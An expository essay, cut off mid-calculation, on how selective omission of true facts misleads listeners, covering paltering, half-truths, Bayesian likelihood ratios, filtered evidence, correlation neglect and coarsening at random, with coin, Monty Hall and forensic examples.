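# How selective omission of true facts can make a listener certain of a falsehood

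## Telling only the truth and still misleading

Selective omission is the practice of leaving out true, relevant facts so that the remaining facts point to a chosen conclusion. It is also called cherry picking, card stacking or one-sided argument, and it is common in advertising, politics, journalism, courtrooms and science. It differs from ordinary lying because each statement is true on its own. Philosophers have mostly debated whether it is a kind of lying and how wrong it is. Separate work in probability and economics studies how far true statements alone can push a listener towards a false belief, and what the listener would have to assume for this to work.

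Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, asked people to imagine selling a car that drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit (about −21 °C). Twice in the past year, however, it would not start, and a mechanic had to fix it both times. When a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, the seller mentions only the smooth drive and the cold start. Nothing in the answer is false, but the buyer may well believe that the car has always started.

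### Lies, palters, half-truths and silence

If the seller had replied "This car has never had problems", that would have been a lie. Under the most widely accepted definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The definition depends on what the speaker believes, so an honest mistake is not a lie, and a true statement can be one. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade is there.

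The effect on the listener is simpler to study if we constrain which facts the speaker can state. A truth-constrained speaker may withhold facts but never says anything false. This speaker cannot give the buyer the flat denial, or say something false by honest mistake.

The seller was instead paltering, which means actively using true statements to create a false impression. Todd Rogers told the Harvard Gazette, in *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), that paltering "has the same effect as lying" while letting people feel less deceptive. The word is old, but its use in this field goes back to *Paltering* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2009), which breaks a full lie into an intent to deceive, a literal falsehood, and a listener who ends up with a false impression. A palter lacks only the literal falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the third condition, since a palter that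 fools nobody is still a palter. Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, gives an example from his own life. Asked about his successes, he might say that he and his partner reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship, leaving out that 10 percent of the pairs reach the finals and that he has more often had worse results.

Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that palters do more total harm than lies, though they admit that a tally would be difficult. There may be only one way to lie about a given matter but many ways to palter about it, and a palterer who is challenged can always claim a misunderstanding.

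Some palters mislead listeners about what the speaker means. When President Clinton said in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky, the deception lay in the present tense, because the relationship had ended months earlier. Selective omission misleads listeners about what a fact is evidence for. The bridge player's listener, for example, understands what he means but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The car seller's answer does both: it sounds like a "no", and a start in bitter cold is some evidence of a healthy engine.

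The term half-truth describes the statement, regardless of the speaker's intent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted an earlier description of half-truths as representations that "state the truth only so far as it goes" and omit critical qualifying information. The seller would be telling a half-truth by saying "A mechanic went over it this year" without explaining why. The Court contrasted half-truths with pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning. In the Court's example, which the legal news site JD Supra quotes, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

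In 2025, Chief Justice Roberts discussed a starker example, recounted in Steptoe's *US Supreme Court Further Constricts Fraud Prosecutions With Thompson Decision*. A surgeon reassures a patient by mentioning a hundred earlier operations of the same kind, but doesn't say that only one of those patients survived. The statement is misleading but not false. SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* reports that the Court held 9–0 that a criminal statute against knowingly false statements does not cover statements that are only misleading. Everyday speech blurs this distinction, partly because "partially true" has two meanings. Haack (2011), in *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, calls them "true-in-part" and "part-of-the-truth". A claim that is true in part also contains something false, so a speaker limited to true statements cannot make it, but can still mislead by telling only part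 of the truth.

The seller's remaining option is to say nothing. Suppose the buyer remarks that the car seems to work perfectly, then changes the subject, and the seller doesn't correct him. Rogers and colleagues call this a lie by omission, though many philosophers would not call it a lie, because the seller makes no statement. Silence is also the weakest of the four tools, because it needs a buyer who already holds the mistaken belief or fails to ask. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that silence can be deception when the other person clearly expects to be told, as when a tax adviser keeps quiet about an exemption. A review of Carson's book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the client's expectation does not show that the adviser intends a false belief. Whatever the adviser intends, a client who counts on hearing about every exemption will take silence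 as a sign that there are none.

A speaker who says only true things can still mislead by paltering (using true statements to create a false impression), telling half-truths or staying silent. Selective omission usually mixes these, with the speaker stating some facts and leaving out others.

The moral argument depends on intent, but an omission can mislead a listener whether or not it was intended. Many philosophers usefully reserve the word "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for both kinds. A seller who has forgotten the two breakdowns leaves the buyer with the same facts as a seller who hides them. A selection of true facts can also mislead when no speaker made it. In an ancient story, the philosopher Diagoras of Melos looked at the votive gifts of people who had prayed during storms at sea and survived. Each gift commemorated a real rescue, but he pointed out that many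 others had prayed and drowned, and nobody had put up a gift for them.

### How a fact changes a belief

Treating belief as a probability can help us measure how wrong a listener has become. Suppose half the cars of this age and price have a faulty starter (an invented figure). Before the seller speaks, the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the starter is sound. This probability is called the prior, and the probability after learning a fact is called the posterior.

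Odds are the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1.

Now suppose that a car with a sound starter starts on 98% of cold mornings, and a car with a faulty one on 49%. If there are 100 cars of each kind, 98 sound cars and 49 faulty ones start on a cold morning. A buyer who learns only that a particular car started knows that it is one of those 147, of which 98 are sound. The probability that the starter is sound has risen from 50% to about 67%, and the odds from 1:1 to 2:1.

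The number that did the work is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a fact is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here it is 98/49, or 2. The general rule, Bayes' theorem in its odds form, is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence that doubles the odds of a hypothesis provides one bit. A likelihood ratio of 8 is three bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024. Bits are convenient because they can be added, while likelihood ratios have to be multiplied. Evidence against a hypothesis counts as negative bits. A sound starter fails on 2 cold mornings in 100 and a faulty one on 51 in 100, so a failed start divides the odds of "sound" by 25.5. That is about −4.7 bits, which four successful starts, at one bit each, would not fully offset.

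We multiply the likelihood ratios for separate mornings because the underlying probabilities multiply. If the starter is sound, the chance that the car starts on two separate mornings is 0.98 × 0.98. If it is faulty, the chance is 0.49 × 0.49. Dividing the first by the second gives 2 × 2, a factor of 2 for each morning. This works only if the facts are independent given the starter's condition, meaning that once the condition is fixed, one morning's result doesn't affect the probability of the next. If the seller and the seller's brother both describe the same cold morning, the second report repeats a fact the buyer has already heard, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the buyer's estimate.

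With independent mornings, starting from even odds, the belief climbs like this:

| Cold starts the buyer learns of | Odds that the starter is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

No number of such facts brings the probability to exactly 1, so "certainty" needs a looser meaning. It can mean a probability above a high threshold, such as 99.9%. The evidence needed to reach that threshold depends on the prior. A buyer who began at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would need twelve cold starts instead of ten. Certainty can also mean a probability that tends to 1 as facts accumulate, in which case the prior hardly matters as long as it is not zero.

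Being certain of a falsehood is different from not knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is and someone who is convinced that it is Riga, when it is Tallinn. Similarly, a buyer who still gives a faulty car a 50% chance of being sound is ignorant, while one who comes to give it a 99.9% chance is badly mistaken. Some philosophers count keeping a person ignorant as "negative deception", and others deny that it is deception at all.

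### Two kinds of listener

Suppose the seller's car has a faulty starter, and on three cold mornings it started once and failed twice. A buyer who heard about all three mornings would multiply the odds that the starter is sound by 2 for the start and divide them by 25.5 for each failure, which gives odds of about 1 to 325, or a 0.3% chance. A buyer who hears only about the start puts that chance at 67%, so omitting the failures leaves the buyer mildly inclined to think the starter is sound instead of nearly certain that it is faulty.

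The 67% figure uses a likelihood ratio of 2, which is correct for a morning picked without regard to how it went, but the seller did not pick it that way. A naive listener treats the reported facts as if the speaker had chosen them without regard to their content, and so counts the cold start as a full bit of evidence. An aware listener updates on the fact that this speaker chose to report these facts, and so compares the probability of hearing this particular sentence if the starter were sound with the probability of hearing it if the starter were faulty.

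The answer depends on the reporting rule, the procedure a speaker uses to decide which facts to report. Suppose the seller remembers ten cold mornings and will mention one good start if there was any. There is practically always one to mention if the starter is sound, and almost always one if it is faulty, because a car with a faulty starter fails on all ten mornings only about once in 840 times. The likelihood ratio of the seller's remark is therefore about 1.001, and an aware buyer who knows this rule stays at 50%. A cold start reported under this rule is filtered evidence, meaning that the buyer hears about it because of what it supports.

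For the aware buyer, too, the seller's motives matter only through their effect on the rule for which mornings get reported. A forgetful seller who remembers only good mornings follows the same rule as a cunning one who mentions only those, so the buyer should discount both reports equally. Buyers usually don't know the rule, and then the seller's motives are a useful clue to it.

One cold start misled even the naive buyer only to a limited extent. It is harder to say when a selection of true facts can make a listener confident of something false. That depends on how many favourable facts the speaker has to choose from, and on how far those facts still persuade a listener who knows or suspects how the speaker chose them.

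## How one-sided true facts add up to false certainty

Coin flips make the arithmetic easy because each flip is a separate fact of known weight. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the listener starts out thinking both equally likely. The heads-biased coin is twice as likely as the tails-biased one to land heads on any flip, so each head is one bit of evidence for heads bias, and each tail is one bit for tails bias.

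Suppose the coin is tails-biased, and 30 flips give 10 heads and 20 tails, the average result for such a coin. A speaker who wants to pass it off as heads-biased reports only the ten heads. The naive listener doubles the odds ten times and reaches 1,024 to 1 for the false hypothesis, a probability of 99.9%. Anyone who saw all 30 flips would have ten bits for heads bias and twenty against, and would reach 1,024 to 1 for tails bias. Leaving out the tails shifts the odds by a factor of about a million.

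Chance would rarely mislead someone this badly if they saw every flip. The complete record favours heads bias by 1,024 to 1 only if heads outnumber tails by ten or more, which happens with a tails-biased coin in about one in 5,200 runs of 30 flips. More generally, complete data will favour a false hypothesis by a factor of k or more with probability at most 1/k, a limit that *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) calls the universal bound. This is because the likelihood ratio in favour of the false hypothesis, averaged over everything that could happen if the truth holds, is exactly 1, so it can reach 1,024 with probability at most 1/1,024. The bound holds even for an experimenter who checks the data after every observation, but it gives no protection against a speaker who picks which observations to show. That speaker needs only ten heads, and a tails-biased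 coin gives at least ten in 57% of runs of 30.

### How many facts the speaker needs

A truth-constrained speaker can't invent heads, so the speaker has to wait for enough of them to turn up. Ten bits takes ten heads, and if only a third of flips are heads, ten heads take about 30 flips. The same reasoning works for any kind of fact:

facts to choose from = target bits ÷ (rate of favourable facts given the truth × bits per favourable fact)

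This is an average, and a speaker wanting a 96% chance of getting at least ten heads would need 45 flips. Each bit doubles the odds, but the number of facts needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Raising the listener's odds from a thousand to one to a million to one takes another 30 flips.

If the truth is lopsided, facts that favour the falsehood may be very rare, but each one is stronger evidence. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay that builds on Yudkowsky's, Zack Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time and a speaker who wants to convince people that it favours tails. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the coin lands tails 99% of the time. A tail is then 99 times more probable under the false hypothesis than under the true one, so it provides about 6.6 bits of evidence. The formula gives 10 ÷ (0.01 × 6.6), or about 151 flips. But the speaker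 can only report whole tails and so needs two, which take 200 flips on average. Davis's speaker has ten thousand flips, and so about a hundred tails to report.

The table gives the same calculation for other coins, in each case with a rival hypothesis that is the mirror image of the truth.

| How often the true coin gives a favourable flip | Bits per favourable flip | Flips needed for ten bits | Odds for the truth if the listener saw them all |
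|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.06 | 354 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 33% | 1 | 30 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 25 | about a billion to 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 32 | about 10²⁴ to 1 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 151 | about 10²⁹⁵ to 1 |

The speaker's job is easiest when about one fact in five is favourable. It is harder with a nearly fair coin, where favourable flips are common but provide almost no evidence, and with a very lopsided one, where they provide strong evidence but are rare. More importantly, the last column shows that overwhelming evidence for the truth barely slows the speaker down, because the naive listener never sees it. The speaker is stopped completely only when the truth rules out favourable facts altogether, as when a coin has tails on both sides and there are no heads to report.

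A speaker who wants to make a large group look bad can usually find many true examples. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a long list of news reports about cardiologists who performed needless surgery for money, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman. The blogger then admits to having picked cardiologists more or less at random, after one of them yelled at him, and to knowing of no evidence that they behave worse than anyone else. The title refers to a fallacy that Alyssa Vance named. If one person in a thousand is a robber in a country of a billion, a speaker can give a million true examples without showing that the country is unusual. Similarly, hundreds of reports about bad cardiologists would exist whether or not cardiologists were unusually bad, but a listener who knows that one example proves little may still think that hundreds must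 prove something.

The listener doesn't know the size of the population the stories come from. Slate Star Codex asks readers how many police officers there are in the United States, and points out that the same number of brutality stories should lead to very different conclusions if the answer is 100,000 than if it is five million. Stories can also mislead in the other direction. In 2015, 58% of likely voters told pollsters that there was a "war on police", though the year was on course to be one of the two safest for American officers since 1887, as measured by the number killed with firearms.

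A researcher with many datasets can likewise select true results that support a false claim. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) calculates the chance that someone comparing two equally good methods can find a dataset on which one seems significantly better. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance is 5% with one dataset and 64% with twenty. Requiring the researcher to report more datasets doesn't solve the problem. If there is no real difference between the methods, about half of a large collection of datasets will favour the chosen method by chance, so the researcher can report nearly half of the collection and still support a false claim.

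### Three things to leave out

The speaker who reports only the heads from a series of coin flips is leaving out contrary facts. This is the most familiar kind of omission and the easiest to suspect, since a listener who hears about ten heads and no tails may wonder whether tails were left out. A speaker who mentions both sides can mislead the listener just as much.

Imagine two accounts of a street accident, one true and one false. Of eight independent witnesses, five support the true account and three support the false one. Each witness's testimony multiplies the odds for the account it supports by four, which is two bits of evidence. Someone who started at even odds and heard all eight would have ten bits for the truth and six against, or odds of 16 to 1 for the truth. If a reporter quotes all three witnesses for the false account but only one for the true account, a reader who started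 at even odds would have six bits for the falsehood and two against, or odds of 16 to 1 for the falsehood.

This reporter has left out corroboration by including only one of the five witnesses who support the true account. Agreement between independent witnesses made that account so probable, and cutting four of them changed the odds by a factor of 256. A reader who checks whether the article gives both sides will still find that it does, and an editor could defend the cuts as removing repetition, since the four witnesses would only have repeated what the fifth said.

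A speaker can also leave out a single fact that explains the others away. Suppose the police find a suspect's fingerprints in the kitchen where a crime took place. If the culprit would leave prints there 90% of the time, and an innocent stranger's prints would be there 0.9% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100. A listener who starts from even odds and hears only about the prints becomes 99% sure of the suspect's guilt. But if the suspect also cooked in that kitchen every day, and this alone would leave prints 95% of the time, the chance of finding prints is 99.5% if the suspect is guilty and about 95% if not. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.05, and a listener who knows about the cooking is only 51% sure.

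Cooking in a kitchen is, by itself, hardly evidence of guilt or innocence. Someone who went through the file fact by fact, asking which side each one helped, might cut it as irrelevant. It matters only because it changes how much the fingerprints count as evidence, so the bits of evidence from each fact taken separately no longer add up to the bits from all the facts taken together.

Forensic scientists distinguish questions about the source of a mark from questions about the activity that left it. In an example from *The evaluation of fingermarks given activity level propositions* (de Ronde, Kokshoorn and colleagues, 2019), a burglar seems to have climbed in over a balcony, and four fingermarks on the railing match an acquaintance of the woman who lives there. He says he leaned on the railing to smoke a cigarette a week earlier. Nobody disputes that the marks are his, but a report that gave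 only the match would not address whether he left them while climbing in or while smoking.

The same group later measured how much an innocent explanation can weaken fingerprint evidence. In *Using case specific experiments to evaluate fingermarks on knives* (de Ronde, Kokshoorn and colleagues, 2021), 24 students stabbed a figure drawn on a Styrofoam plate and, a week apart, cut up gingerbread with an identical knife. The researchers had in mind the murder of Meredith Kercher in Italy, where the prosecution called a kitchen knife the murder weapon and the defence said that Amanda Knox, whose DNA was on the handle, had used it for cooking. (The courts eventually acquitted her.) Every student left marks on the handle in both tasks, so the researchers gave handle marks the same probability, 0.96, under either account, for a likelihood ratio of 1. Marks on the blade did help distinguish the two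 accounts, because 13 students touched the blade while cutting food and only one did while stabbing. An innocent explanation can therefore make "her prints were on the knife" worthless as evidence even when "her prints were on the blade" would still be informative.

Omission can also make a correlation look like causation. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) shows that if two variables really are correlated, a speaker can present just those two and persuade a naive listener, who cannot tell correlation from causation, that one causes the other. In the paper's example, a union organiser points out to workers that union members earn more. The correlation may be genuine, but to judge whether membership raises wages, the workers need to know about anything else that affects both, and the organiser has no reason to mention it.

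These differences make it hard to judge an account by how much of the record it keeps. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of the facts from news articles that survive discussions among language models, notes that losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when many remain. In the fingerprint case, the speaker could pass on every fact in the file except one and still mislead the listener.

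### When the listener goes along with it

True facts that favour a falsehood make a listener certain of it only if the listener trusts that they are a fair sample, does not notice what is missing, and has no second source that would fill the gap.

Omission misleads mainly because listeners trust that they have been told everything relevant. A doctor who reads the published trials of a drug as if they were all the trials is a naive listener, and the assumption is often wrong. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a review of 4,209 trials whose results legally had to be reported to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. Only 40.9% were reported within the one-year limit.

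Listeners trust a speaker for longer if they don't notice the omissions. Ten heads in a row would look odd even from a heads-biased coin, which produces such a run less than 2% of the time. The speaker can avoid this by also reporting five of the tails. A heads-biased coin produces ten heads and five tails on average in 15 flips, and this report still gives the naive listener odds of 32 to 1 for the falsehood, or 97% confidence. But it provides half as many bits of evidence as ten heads alone, so reaching 1,024 to 1 would take 60 flips instead of 30.

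Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, shows that a sender with a large dataset can do best by dropping observations until the rest looks like a natural sample from a more favourable world. Gao notes that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. The only visible sign of the omission is that the dataset is smaller, and a listener can notice this only if they know how large it should be. In Gao's model, where listeners take selection into account, a sender can't mislead them at all if they know the dataset's original size.

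Selective reporting may leave no trace, even in a whole body of published results. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) considers journals that are more likely to publish a finding the more strongly it points to a real effect in the hoped-for direction. The published results can look exactly like honestly reported results from a world where the true effects are different. No test of the published numbers alone could tell the two apart, or put an upper limit on how much the selection has distorted them.

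A second source can help where inspection fails. Yudkowsky observes that most legal systems rely on two biased people being easier to find than one unbiased person. If the prosecution and the defence each present whatever suits them, the court should see everything. This works for the coin even when the listener is completely naive. A rival speaker who reports only tails contributes twenty bits of evidence for a tails bias, the first speaker's heads contribute ten against it, and the listener ends up at the correct odds of 1,024 to 1 for a tails bias. This works only if the rival has access to the same flips and wants to report the ones that the first speaker hides.

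Many sources are no better than one if they all leave out the same things. Davis imagines a town dominated by the Green faction, where anyone who mentions more than one fact favourable to the rival Blues for every three favourable to the Greens gets into social trouble. If there are three facts of each kind, each resident can safely mention all three green facts but only one blue one. Different residents choose different blue facts, so all of them come up somewhere, but only a third as often as the green ones. A newcomer who asks around will find a lot of agreement and no sign of a cover-up. Davis's measure of how evenly the town discusses the facts shows only a modest loss compared with a town that discusses them all equally. The loss is much worse for a newcomer who counts every mention as new evidence, because every three residents provide nine green mentions and only three blue, although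 the facts are evenly split.

### Counting the same fact more than once

The newcomer's second problem is that repeated mentions are not independent facts, which makes selective omission work faster. Alan Turing explained the need for independence in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime codebreaking paper released decades later and typeset as Turing (2015). In one example, he estimates the odds that a man died of heart failure, given that he died in bed, that his father died of heart failure, and that his bedroom was on the ground floor. With Turing's invented figures, the three facts multiply the odds by 2.7, 2.4 and 10, for a combined factor of 64. But if bedridden men tend to move to the ground floor, dying in bed and sleeping downstairs may both result from the same long illness, and multiplying their factors counts that illness twice.

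*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be somewhat better evidence, but still weaker than two that had each sent a reporter. A speaker who says only true things can easily exploit this by saying "Three newspapers have reported it" and omitting the fact that explains why all three ran the story, which is that they used the same wire report.

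Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how many independent reports several from one source are worth. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time, and reports from the same source may share errors to varying degrees. Three agreeing reports are worth three independent ones if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the correlation between errors is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies. For measurements with normally distributed errors, an older formula gives the worth of k reports with correlation ρ as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. This approaches 1/ρ as k grows, so at a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand reports are worth only about 3.3 independent ones.

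The odds have no such ceiling for a listener who ignores the correlation. A single report that is right 65% of the time gives odds of about 1.9 to 1. If the listener hears it from twelve outlets and treats each as independent, the odds rise to almost 1,700 to 1, when they should have stayed at 1.9. The speaker also needs fewer facts. If a listener to the coin speaker hears about each head from two people and counts it twice, five heads will shift the odds as much as ten would, and the speaker can get five heads from 15 flips.

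A listener who counts every source only once, as a defence against repetition, throws away real evidence if the reports are partly independent. Shao and colleagues gave several language models this instruction. When the reports erred independently, Anthropic's claude-opus-5-5 and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol followed it in all 744 test cases and ended up further from the correct probabilities than without it. Treating the five accident witnesses as a single source would be the same mistake.

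A sender with enough linked signals can go beyond exaggeration and make a listener think a falsehood is more likely than the truth. *Persuasion with correlation neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studies a listener who knows how reliable each signal is but wrongly assumes that the signals are independent. Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1, with even prior odds, and the sender has ten signals that are each right 60% of the time. When the truth is 1, the sender arranges for all ten to read 1 a third of the time, and for exactly four to read 1 and six to read 0 the rest of the time. Each signal still reads 1 in 60% of cases overall, so checking it on its own would reveal nothing wrong. But a listener who sees six 0s and four 1s will think the odds are 2.25 to 1 that the truth is 0. The sender reverses this scheme when the truth is 0, and so fools the listener two-thirds of the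 time. A single signal strong enough to bring the listener to 2 to 1 odds could fool them at most a third of the time, and repeating one signal could never fool them more than half the time.

Levy and colleagues prove that, as the number of signals grows, the sender can bring this listener arbitrarily close to any chosen belief, whatever the truth is, with a probability that approaches 1. They describe this as a worst case, since it assumes that the listener suspects no correlation and that the sender can arrange the signals in advance. In the ten-signal example, a listener who knew the arrangement would never be fooled, because four or ten 1s can occur only if the truth is 1, and six 1s or none only if it is 0.

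## What a listener who suspects selection should believe

A listener can correct for selection without any new mathematics. An aware listener uses Bayes' theorem as before, but puts in the speaker's report of X instead of X itself:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(speaker reports X, if A is true) ÷ P(speaker reports X, if B is true)

Yudkowsky writes in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that "the spoken sentence is not the fact itself." A listener who knows how two speakers pick the facts they report may have to draw opposite conclusions when each says the same true sentence.

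His example is the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides a prize. The contestant picks door 1, and the host then opens door 2, which is empty. Whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule for choosing which door to open, even though the contestant sees the same empty door in every version.

| Host's rule | Chance of seeing an empty door 2 if the prize is behind door 1 | The same if it is behind door 3 | Chance that switching wins |
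|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens an empty door only if the contestant picked the prize | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the host has to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3. If the prize is behind door 1, the host could open door 2 or door 3, and the table assumes a random choice. The host is therefore twice as likely to open door 2 when the prize is behind door 3 as when it is behind door 1. Many people get this version wrong because they update only on the fact that door 2 is empty, which would leave the other two doors equally likely.

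Yudkowsky's biased coin is another example. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* works out what the listener should believe under two reporting rules. If the speaker always reports those three flips, however they land, the listener has three bits of evidence for heads bias, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips must have been tails. The listener then has three bits for heads bias and seven against, which gives odds of 1 to 16, or a probability of 0.06.

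A speaker might also report three heads whenever ten flips include at least three. This happens 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with a tails-biased one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so the listener learns very little and should put the probability that the coin is heads-biased at 0.59.

Davis concludes from the gap between 0.89 and 0.06 that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A speaker who announces "I only mention heads" does not mislead a listener who knows the number of flips, because the listener can infer that the unmentioned flips were tails. The harm occurs when a listener is wrong about how the speaker chooses which flips to mention.

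### The evidence that the naive listener leaves out

The correction follows a principle that philosophers call the requirement of total evidence. Rudolf Carnap's 1950 version, quoted in *Crowdsourced science* (2016), is that "the total evidence available must be taken as basis" for judging how well a hypothesis is confirmed. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) quotes the statistician I. J. Good as adding that a decision-maker should use all the available evidence if doing so costs next to nothing. The naive listener uses every fact they hear but still falls short of the requirement, because they also know that the speaker chose to mention those facts and don't take that into account.

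Selection misleads only by keeping facts from the listener, so it stops mattering once the listener has the whole record. A listener who can see all 30 flips can ignore which ones a speaker points at. Senn (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that a Bayesian's conclusion about a quantity is the same whether someone chose the quantity before or after looking at the data.

The principle can fail for readers who use evidence crudely, for example by subtracting the number of published negative studies from the number of positive ones. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* points out that one negative study alone is mild evidence against a hypothesis, while three positive and four negative studies are strong evidence for it, because false positives are rare. The difference is minus one in both cases, so a reader who looks only at that number cannot tell them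 apart, and can sometimes judge better when journals hold some studies back.

In 1985 the statistician Glenn Shafer argued for a stricter requirement, that learning B justifies the usual update on B only if a protocol had already identified B as something one might learn. A protocol specifies what a person could find out at each stage and under what conditions, so it includes the speaker's reporting rule. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, retell his card puzzle. A dealer shuffles the ace and two of hearts with the ace and two of spades, and gives a colleague two of the four cards. The chance that both are aces is 1 in 6. If the dealer asks "Do you have an ace?" and the colleague says yes, the chance rises to 1 in 5. If the dealer instead asks about the ace of hearts and the colleague says yes, the chance rises to 1 in 3.

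Now suppose that the colleague answers the first question and then adds, "I have the ace of hearts." If the colleague always names a suit, and picks one at random when holding both aces, the chance of two aces stays at 1 in 5. If the colleague mentions the ace of hearts whenever it is in the hand, the chance is 1 in 3. If the colleague names a suit only when holding both aces, the hand certainly contains both. The dealer never agreed on a rule for volunteered remarks, and people volunteer most of what they tell each other.

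Bayesians commonly reply that a listener should condition on everything, including the fact of having learned it. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, answers that this tacitly reintroduces the protocol, and that people often cannot supply one. In his example, ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways, so a speaker could make 2^1,024 different statements about them, and the listener would need to know how likely the speaker was to choose each one.

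Shafer was slightly less strict in an earlier paper, *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*. He warned that updating on whatever information arrives leaves people open to paradox and perhaps to "manipulation by those supplying the information". But he allowed that an argument without a protocol can still persuade, so long as nobody chose the information in a systematically biased way. That allowance is reasonable for readings from a weather station, but it is of little use against a speaker who has an interest in what the listener believes.

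### When taking facts at face value is correct

The naive update gives the right answer exactly when the speaker meets a condition that statisticians who work with missing data call "coarsening at random". As Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities*, the speaker must be equally likely to make the report in every possible world where it is true. A speaker who always reports flips four, six and nine meets this condition. "Flips four, six and nine came up heads" is true in 128 of the 1,024 possible sequences, and this speaker would say it in all 128. A speaker who reports every head fails the condition, because they would give exactly that list in only one of the 128.

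van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, have an example with a die. Someone rolls it out of sight and truthfully says that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The obvious conclusion is that a 3 has probability 1/4. But suppose that the only other thing this person ever says is "3, 4, 5 or 6", and that they choose at random when both would be true. In 6,000 rolls there will be about 1,000 threes, and the speaker will announce "1, 2, 3 or 4" after 500 of them. The speaker will make that announcement about 3,000 times in all, so the right probability is 500/3,000, or 1/6. Nobody in this story is trying to deceive anyone.

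Grünwald and Halpern prove that the naive update is safe under every possible rule for choosing what to report only when no two of the available reports can be true at once, which leaves the speaker no choice. Selective omission requires a choice, so a listener who suspects it can't rely on this guarantee. In Monty Hall, the naive answer cannot be right for both of the doors that the host might open. It is right when door 2 opens only if the host always opens door 2 when the prize is behind door 1, the contestant's pick. But then a contestant who saw door 3 open would know that the prize was behind door 2.

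The listener can't tell from the reports alone, however many they hear, whether coarsening at random holds. Grünwald and Halpern describe a theorem of Gill, van der Laan and Robins, which shows that any pattern of reports is compatible with coarsening at random. They add that making it fit may mean giving zero probability to worlds the listener had thought possible, so the listener can use background knowledge to rule it out.

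A listener who doesn't know the speaker's selection rule can prepare for the worst one. Van Ommen and colleagues treat the update as a game against a quizmaster who wants the listener to predict badly. After hearing "1, 2, 3 or 4", the safest prediction under a standard way of scoring forecasts gives 1 and 2 a third each, and 3 and 4 a sixth each. In Monty Hall, the same method gives 1/3 for the contestant's door and 2/3 for the other. It limits the expected loss whatever the rule is. They acknowledge that real speakers seldom try to be as uninformative as possible; newspapers, for example, mostly want to sell copies. A listener who knows something about the speaker can usually do better by weighing the likely rules.

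### Not knowing how many facts there were

In the coin example, the listener knew that there were ten flips. Usually a listener doesn't know how much the speaker had to choose from. Suppose that a speaker reports every head, and that the listener knows this rule but knows only that the number of flips follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 30. The number of heads then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 20 for a heads-biased coin and 10 for a tails-biased one. The probability of exactly k events when the mean is m is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, so for ten reported heads:

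likelihood ratio = (20¹⁰ × e⁻²⁰) ÷ (10¹⁰ × e⁻¹⁰) = 2¹⁰ × e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

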